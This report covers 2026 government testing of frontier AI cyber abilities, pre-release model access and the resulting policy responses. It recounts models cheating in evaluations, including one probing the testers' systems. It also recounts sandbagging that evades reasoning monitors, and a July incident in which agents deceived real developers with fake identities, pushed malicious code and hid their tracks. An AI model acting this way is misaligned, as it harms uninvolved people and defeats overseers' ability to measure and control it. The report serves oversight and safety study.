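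The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that the institute analysed 475 runs for each model. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Those rates correspond to about 67 and 37 runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, so the institute thinks training has a large effect on the behaviour.

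In the most striking case, the testers had accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage.

The institute found the cheating with an automated monitor, a second model that reviewed each run. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning, or chain of thought, often didn't mention it. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

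Cheating can make a score ambiguous even when testers detect all of it. Suppose a model solves a task without cheating in 50 of 100 runs, gets the answer by cheating in 20 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 70% if testers count the cheating runs as successes, 50% if they count them as failures, and 62.5% if they discard them. None of these is obviously right, because the model might have solved the task in some of those 20 runs if it had been unable to cheat. The institute reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and warns that cheating can invalidate an evaluation entirely.

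The institute has people read the transcripts to check its published results for cheating. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating in those results has gone undetected. No tester can claim more than that, because undetected cheating would look like success. Testers can also remove opportunities to cheat, and the institute ran Zero Energy with no internet connection. But reading transcripts takes time that testers may not have before a release. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens, which is probably too much for anyone to read in full.

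### Evaluation awareness

According to the institute, the main limitation of the September results is that Astra may have noticed signs that other models were simulating its environment and changed its behaviour. It might have behaved better because it suspected that someone was watching, or attacked more freely because it suspected that the victims weren't real. OpenAI also acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its own tests can establish about Astra's behaviour.

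In April 2026, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI reported that, despite its initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. Testers may therefore leave identifying clues in an environment they believe is anonymous.

For the September test, the institute read the transcripts and compared them with real incidents. It concluded from both that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation. The comparison helps because real systems don't have a simulation's flaws, but testers can use it only for failures that have already happened. The institute described how to find new kinds of failure before they occur as an urgent open question.

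Test awareness is less of a problem for tests of ability, such as Zero Energy. A model told to break into a network may infer that the network is artificial and still use its full ability. The result is misleading only if the model deliberately underperforms.

### Deliberate underperformance

The evidence on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, has become less reassuring since the institute searched past transcripts in 2025. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade monitors that read their chain of thought, at least when pushed to do so. It found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in unrelated text.

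These experiments show that Astra can sandbag when told to, but nobody has shown that it does so unprompted. They still make searches like the institute's less conclusive, because a model with Astra's abilities might sandbag without leaving any written sign of its intention. OpenAI itself wrote that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

In December 2025 the institute published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. It tested them in an auditing game, in which one team hides a behaviour in some models and another tries to find it. Testers can also train a model further on correct solutions, which may draw out a hidden ability, but the institute often can't do this. Until a reliable method exists, sandbagging is a reason to distrust low scores, but it doesn't cast doubt on the Zero Energy successes because it can't raise a score.

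### What developers and governments did with the results

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview when it announced the model, before the institute published its results. It also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software, according to a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests, and that no catastrophe had followed its release. The institute's results support the claim of similar performance. On expert-level challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, in a later comparison than the one that produced the 73%. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 with safeguards that took the institute's testers hours to break.

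OpenAI also took its main precautions before the institute published anything about Astra. In August 2026 it paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security controls, and promised to let government agencies test it. In September it rated Astra's cyber risk "Critical", the level for which its own rules require the strongest safeguards. OpenAI based this rating on its own investigation, in which Astra built an attack that escaped from a web browser and ran commands on the computer. It said its safeguards had to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by criminals. The institute's simulated supply-chain attacks provided independent evidence that unauthorised actions by the model were a real danger, but the details became public only weeks after the release began.

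The results had a clearer effect on the British government's advice. After the May tests, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said cyber abilities were advancing "much faster than we expected", in remarks reposted by longform.social. The government also tried using the models for defence. In a month-long pilot described by the testing company Intertek (2026), teams helped by the institute scanned the code of nine government organisations for weaknesses.

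The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day the institute announced the result. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He advised them to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that they couldn't monitor or update. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the models could break into some share of British company networks without human help, but he did not claim that they could reliably break into any well-secured organisation or evade a capable security team. Help Net Security reports that he expected open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027.

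## The UK testing incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of the UK institute's cyber evaluations used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. Nobody had told them to, and the institute did not notice until 28 July. It ended the tests within an hour of the first alert and published an account on 4 August.

### What the agents did

The institute ran the evaluation to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It tested seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge. The agents worked on virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems, but they could use the open internet. The testers had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

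In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went outside the scope in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models had no incidents in their 44 runs. These proportions are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

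That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. According to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, it had concluded that this might give it a way into the system it was supposed to attack. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several people to vouch for its code. It also sent messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding tools. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under another name. GPT-5.6 Sol put a malicious server on the internet and broke into an account that another agent had created.

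The institute calls the evidence mixed on whether the Mythos 5 agent understood that its targets were real. In reasoning that the institute published, the agent judged that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably genuine. Yet it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Coincidental matches in keywords and internet addresses had led it to pick out two people with no connection to the test. Whether it knew they were real matters for judging the model, since deceiving a character in an exercise is different from knowingly deceiving a stranger, but the developers faced the same danger either way.

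### Discovery and harm

Nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran, so the institute learned of the incident from its general security monitoring. On the morning of 28 July, this monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If the agent had contacted the same people over an ordinary connection, the institute might have taken longer to notice.

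The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code it had submitted. The institute declared a security incident, ended every run and isolated the machines. Later that day it disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the NCSC, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules, and helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had interacted with. Even so, the agents had tried to deceive several people who never agreed to take part in the experiment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the agents had nearly succeeded, that stopping them had depended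 on people being careful, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### Why a realistic test can reach real people

A human attacker can download software, look up a target and write to its employees. Testers who don't let a model do these things may underestimate how much it could help an attacker. The institute had switched off the classifiers for the same reason. But an agent with an attacker's tools and goal can also reach the people an attacker could reach. The institute had accepted this risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

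Mistakes in the test contributed to the incident. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the task's scope. The institute thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, and the most striking case in its study of cheating involved a task that was accidentally impossible. But the faulty prompt only partly explains the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

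The institute and OpenAI describe the agents' instructions differently. The institute says it had not specifically prohibited social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) or this use of the internet. OpenAI said its model had used the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. Both accounts could be true if the prompt set a general scope without mentioning these particular actions. A model that exploits a gap in its instructions should be easier to correct than one that ignores a clear ban. But the institute's September simulation with GPT-6 Astra showed that clearer instructions may not be enough.

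The institute could also have reduced the risk without giving up much realism. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed, but a list of approved sites would have been enough for that. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations outside the cyber ranges. The open connection therefore created far more risk than its stated purpose required. The institute later ran Zero Energy without an internet connection, which shows that evaluators can still learn a great deal about a model's abilities from an isolated range.

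Diario TI's article *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* outlines a way to make tests more realistic in stages. Testers would begin with simulated networks and invented targets, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would use outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of permitted destinations and a person approving the agent's actions.

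Attacks that depend on deceiving people are the hardest to test safely. Testers can simulate the people, but a model may notice and behave differently. This problem complicated the follow-up work in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. A test on the live internet might help settle the question, but it would expose more strangers to the model.

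### The pause and the changes

After the incident the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it resumed them:

1. Tighter control of internet access. The institute would build fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, and testers would have to justify internet access instead of providing it by default.
2. Monitoring in real time. New monitors would watch each evaluation as it ran and be able to flag or block actions outside its scope.
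3. Safer evaluation design. Testers would assume that a capable model might exceed its task and would limit in advance what it could reach. They would also check that each task was correctly specified and that a model could solve it by the intended route.

On 1 October the institute announced that it had made all three changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its evaluations (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). During the pause, which lasted about two months, the institute could still do some work on cyber risks using simulations such as the September test of GPT-6 Astra.

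The AI Security Institute described these changes as the first phase of a longer effort, and its statement that "most" evaluations had resumed implies that some had not. It was also checking whether it had missed earlier incidents. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, according to iTnews. It said that month that it could not yet estimate how likely behaviour like Mythos 5's attempted attack was in other settings. On 23 October it published a further analysis of why the model had attempted the attack.

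The government also drew wider lessons from the incident. On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the institute, the NCSC and the culture department, which has a minister for cyber security, would develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). He also promised to amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

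### Similar incidents and the American practices

Developers and their contractors had similar failures in 2026, though the causes differed. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems through test environments supplied by others, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. In one case a model published a malicious software package that real computers downloaded and ran. Two of the affected organisations were unaware until Anthropic told them. In a test that the contractor Irregular ran for OpenAI, a supposedly isolated environment had an internet connection, and the name of a fictional target matched a real website, which the model attacked. Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents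 escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The UK institute's agents did not need to escape, because the testers had deliberately given them internet access.

On 16 October the US centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published their ten voluntary practices for such cases. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies may be explicit or implicit, so an agent can cause a control incident without disobeying a written rule. The disagreement over what the UK institute's prompt prohibited therefore has little bearing on whether the case meets the definition.

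The practices cover five stages. This table compares some of them, as The Vanguard USA reports them, with what the institute did in July and afterwards.

| Stage | What the US agencies recommend | What the UK institute did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Give agents only the access they need, through a list of approved destinations and a monitored gateway | Gave agents open internet access |
| Detection | Define each agent's limits and place digital tripwires beyond them | Noticed Tor traffic through general monitoring, three days after the behaviour began |
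| Response | Have rules for shutting agents down, and preserve the evidence | Ended all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert |
| Recovery | Check monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms before restarting | Paused its highest-risk tests and strengthened its controls before resuming |
| Reporting | Share details with the agencies, and with the public as early as feasible where appropriate | Published an account after a week |

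The institute did much better after the alert than before. The American agencies also recommend that outside auditors assess an organisation's controls, and that the organisation start or resume tests only when its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The recommendations are voluntary, but organisations must still meet any legal duties to report cyber security incidents.

### Added risk or useful disclosure

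One reading of the incident is that public testers add to the danger they are supposed to reduce. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, introduced the news with "It happened again" and described the institute as having accidentally attacked other organisations. This reading has merit because the configurations of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the institute tested were not commercially available. The developers on GitHub were exposed to an agent without its usual classifiers only because the institute was testing it.

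Closing the institute would leave most of this danger in place, because developers need to run similar tests to learn what their own models can do. Anthropic's review alone covered more than 141,000 runs. A public tester still adds runs of its own, and if it contains its agents badly, they can do as much damage as a company's.

Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* takes the more favourable view that the institute is uncovering behaviour developers had not anticipated. The institute likewise wrote that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour in "a controlled evaluation". That is generous, because the testers had set out to compare two ranges and did not know the agents were acting on the live internet. The institute deserves more credit for what it disclosed than for how it discovered the behaviour. It named the models, gave the number of runs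 and listed its own mistakes. But companies disclosed their incidents too, and the institute could hardly have kept this one secret after its agents posted on a public website.

People also disagree about the underlying cause. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, many AI safety researchers attribute the summer's incidents at AI companies to a failure of alignment (the effort to make models act as people intend), while cyber security specialists mostly blame a failure to take basic precautions. The essay draws lessons from both views and argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

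Both explanations fit the British case. Basic precautions would probably have prevented it, since an agent limited to approved sites could not have written to a stranger. But they would only have contained the agent's willingness to deceive people, not removed it. The case for liability also seems to apply to a public tester, which chooses its agents' tools and safeguards just as a company does.

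The published account of the incident comes mainly from the institute, which had to judge its own conduct. In August it said it intended to have METR independently review the incident, but the two organisations had not yet agreed on the scope. Such a review could check whether the 19 actions were the only ones, and whether the new controls would have stopped them.

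## Access to models before release

The UK institute could run its July tests only because Anthropic and OpenAI had given it model configurations that customers could not buy. No law required the companies to do this. Developers share unreleased models with governments under voluntary agreements, most of which date from 2024 or later.

The UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it in June 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding with the US institute, promising it access to their models before and after release. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

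### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared methods and findings. They gave the developers their initial results before release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their time with Claude only as "a limited period of access", so outsiders can't tell whether they had days or weeks.

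The institutes tested Claude and o1 on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also attacked Claude's safeguards. Staff first ran trials on a separate set of tasks to find faults in their own prompts and practice environments that might have held the models back. They corrected these faults and then ran the full tests. Some faults remained in the o1 tests, so they made more corrections and ran everything again.

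US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the upgraded Claude solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, one challenge fewer than the best of the older models used for comparison, which solved 35%. Given ten attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 45% of the same set, compared with 35% for the best older model. With so few challenges, o1's score has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so even its lead is uncertain. On the UK institute's easier hacking tasks, o1 scored 79%, below the best older model's 90%.

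The biology tests showed how much a result can depend on the testers' preparation. Claude scored well below human experts on most multiple-choice questions, but it beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when the US institute gave it specialist software. Testers without time to set up the software would have missed this. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings. Both institutes found that existing jailbreaks usually got past the version of Claude's safeguards they tested.

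The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that either model was safe to release. They examined a few kinds of risk for a short time, and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They also expected users to find better techniques after release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the early version of o1 they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned to add. The testers adapted their software to the faults, but a version that used tools better might have scored higher.

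### What each kind of access reveals and costs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. More access generally makes the findings more reliable, but it exposes more of the developer's secrets and takes more of its staff's time.

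With black-box access, testers send prompts to the unreleased model and read its answers. They can find obvious dangerous abilities and some jailbreaks. The security risk is low because the model can stay on the developer's servers. But testers can't try every possible prompt, and this method is unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

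Testers can measure a model's abilities directly by using a "helpful only" version, which has its safeguards switched off. The developer may also supply checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The main drawback is the risk of misuse, since a malicious tester could use an unprotected model to plan a cyberattack. The July incident showed that such a model can also cause trouble for well-meaning testers.

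Testers who can read a model's chain of thought have a better chance of telling whether it failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it chose not to. They may also see it considering something dangerous. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access too, so they regard it as one of the less risky things to share. OpenAI has since found that models like GPT-6 Astra can evade monitors that read their reasoning, so the chain of thought is probably less informative now than when they wrote.

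Grey-box access lets testers see some of what happens inside a model or train it further on their own data. Further training can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Testers may also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token. Suppose a model picks a dangerous option on a multiple-choice question once in a thousand times. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that option at least once, but with the log-probabilities they can read off the 0.1% after one attempt. This works less well for long answers, because the same dangerous advice can be worded in too many ways for testers to add up all the probabilities.

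Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, which a developer may want to keep from competitors. If testers' training data or notes on bypassing the safeguards leaked, criminals could use them.

White-box access gives testers full access to a model's internals, so they can inspect and alter its activity while it runs and train it towards any goal they choose. Researchers have used these methods on open-weight models to uncover harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging that questioning alone missed. The greatest danger for the developer is that someone reconstructs or steals the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers could limit this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having testers work on site. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a private company's closed model.

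Testers can better decide what to test for if they have a list of the dangerous subjects in the training data. If the developer says it removed certain material, they can check whether the model has learned it anyway. If they have the developer's own test results, they can look for gaps in them. But detailed descriptions of the data could help a competitor copy the model. Developers can sometimes share a conclusion without the evidence. For example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This protected OpenAI's secrets, but METR had to trust the assurance without seeing the evidence.

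Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels, in which each level includes the access below it:

| Level | Added access to the model | Added information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, versions without safeguards, visible reasoning | Outline of training data, list of safeguards and how well they work | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Further training, log-probabilities, filters' responses | Settings used in the product, how the developer ran its tests | A significant jump in ability |
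| 3 | Full access to the internals and filters | Detailed training data, complete internal test reports | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the tests |

### How long testers get

Charnock and colleagues would also require at least 20 business days for evaluation at the first two levels of access, and more at the third. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats the same 20-day minimum as appropriate for most evaluations. The UK institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which was too short to meet even the lowest level.

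In a week, testers can run their existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests for an unfamiliar ability, build better tools for the model or repeat a test that went wrong. Partly for this reason, the UK institute prepares its methods and drafts its reports in advance, but it can't prepare for unexpected abilities.

Longer tests require more support from the developer's engineers and may delay the release. If the developer keeps changing the model during testing, the findings may apply to a version that nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues suggest that better access can partly make up for a shortage of time, for instance because testers who see log-probabilities need fewer attempts. But hundreds of pages about the training data are less useful to testers who have only a week to read them.

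Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days of access, but their survey relied on public information, so private arrangements may have allowed more time. The UK institute worked on GPT-5 for about three months, but it was attacking successive prototypes of the safeguards instead of measuring one finished model.

### The withheld models of September 2026

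In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved partners that did not include the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

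Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and that its relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". A tester doesn't need to test models that are only slightly better than the last, but it can't be sure which ones those are without testing them.

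On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cyber security policy. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that an unnamed senior official explained the request to Politico by saying that the developers are American and that Washington had treated every new frontier model this way. If so, either American officials examined Astra before the British did or the policy had exceptions.

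A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply. The companies had reason to take such a request seriously because the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

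The dispute appeared to end on 12 October, when AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Google had said it would restrict that model to vetted cyber security experts. Narayan said the government had worked with Washington and the companies to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph had already reported that the White House changed course after Narayan lobbied it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

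Some of this rests on public statements by named people, and some does not:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release | De Zoete's letter to Parliament |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for an American review | Unnamed sources who spoke to Politico, and an unnamed British official who spoke to Bloomberg |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Inference in press reports |
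| The White House reversed its position | The Telegraph's report; Narayan confirmed talks with the US government, but ministers never confirmed a general loss of access |
| The institute is testing Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan's public announcement |

The request seems well supported, since officials from both countries described it and neither government publicly denied it in the coverage that followed. LBC's claim that the White House's move led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 is less well supported, because Anthropic released the model more than three weeks before Politico's story and nobody has published the date of the request. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* adds that the company was working with the US government to widen access, which suggests officials had some say in who received it.

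The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model Narayan named in his announcement was Google's. According to The Indian Express, he did not specify all the models the institute was testing, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

Later evidence is clearer for OpenAI. Help Net Security reports that in December the institute published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested with their safeguards disabled. An ordinary customer could not have run those tests, but they don't show whether the institute received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, the point in dispute.

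In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access had returned after 17 days. That is the time between the reports in Politico and the Telegraph, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. Nearly six weeks passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's speech. Even a 17-day interruption could matter, because a developer can announce and release a model in that time.

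When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

### What developers have promised

Companies could make access more dependable by committing to it in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. Twelve developers published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies made safety commitments that included external evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

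The median score was 18%, with Anthropic the highest at 34% and Cohere the lowest at 8%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promises outside testing "where appropriate" can decide for each model whether to allow it, who does it and how long the testers get. An institute that is left out would struggle to show that the company had broken its promise.

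Some companies have weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks, often without explaining why. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. The fine gives these commitments some legal force, but it may also encourage companies to commit to less.

Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic had the best framework of the twelve and had often given the UK institute early access, yet it withheld Mythos 5.1. The study's criteria may set too high a standard for a young industry, but Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched its competitors' best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%. Companies could therefore make clearer promises without any new method of testing.

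### Whether voluntary access is enough

The main advantage of voluntary access is speed. The UK institute was testing an unreleased model within about seven months of its founding, while legislation has taken much longer. When asked about compulsory testing in July 2025, a minister told Parliament that the government would introduce an AI bill. Fifteen months later, Narayan said only that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

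Testers may also get more candid help when developers give them access voluntarily. OpenAI's close cooperation with the institute on GPT-5 is an example. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be harder to make an engineer point out that the testers had set it up badly. Developers are more likely to share such information with testers who they trust to keep it secret and who can't fine them for what they find.

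In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the UK institute had been unable to get some companies' models for testing before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the MPs asked the next government to name any company that had refused. Companies have no legal duty to give access, so publicity is one of the few ways to put pressure on them, but the government has mostly declined to use it. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested.

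This discretion may help keep companies cooperative, but it means the public usually learns of a refusal only through a leak or a letter. Parliament has had trouble getting answers too. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request.

The September dispute also showed that Britain could lose access even if the developer wanted to provide it, because the developer's own government could object. If the UK institute had to wait for the American government's 30-day review and then took the 20 business days in the EU code, the two tests would take about two months, and a developer in a hurry would probably shorten the British one.

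A British law would solve only part of this problem. It could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, much as EU law gives the AI Office a right of access. But Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain, so such a rule might not have covered it. If American officials forbade a company to share a model, the company would have to break one country's rules or keep the model out of Britain. A law would be more useful against a developer that preferred not to cooperate, as some apparently did in 2024.

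Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to help private British testing firms become trusted suppliers and to do more research, such as on how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This work would continue if Washington cut off access again, but it would not replace pre-release tests. Without early access, the institute would learn about a dangerous new ability at the same time as everyone else.

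Even dependable access before release may come too late. According to Inc. Russia, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned in a 29 November letter to the prime minister that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. An agent that escapes its controls inside a company can do damage without any customer having used it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Testers would need access during development to examine such models in time, which is one reason for proposals to embed evaluators in the companies. The institute planned to publish draft standards on monitoring advanced models and on transparency about automated research, but these too would be voluntary.

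## The US centre and classified testing

The US centre should find it easier than the British institute to obtain unreleased models, because most leading developers are American. But it has much less money, and in June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of deciding which models have dangerous cyber abilities. The NSA is to use a classified test, so the public may never learn how the strongest models did.

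### From safety to security

When it was called the US AI Safety Institute, the centre drafted guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models, according to NIST. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered safeguards as well as abilities. Anthropic gave the centre and the UK institute several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. Both bodies attacked these filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They found a range of weaknesses, some after release, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the filters.

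The Trump administration removed "safety" from the centre's name in June 2025. A month later, the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre new tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, these include comparing American systems with those of adversaries, tracking how widely people use foreign AI, and looking for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' models. Under the plan, the centre must also publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The Congressional Research Service sees a similar shift across federal policy, from safety (such as giving models human values) to security threats such as cyberattacks.

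The centre's purpose has changed more than its methods. It tested Claude and o1 on biology and hacking in 2024, and its 2026 assessments still covered both. But its best-known public reports now compare Chinese models with American ones.

By May 2026 the centre also had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. That month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing these agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Outsiders had known little about the terms of the earlier agreements, and the removal left them with even less information.

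### Tests of Chinese models

The centre can test open-weight models without their developers' consent. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others private, the latter built with universities and federal agencies. It concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

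The clearest differences were in security. The testers gave agents malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In a simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

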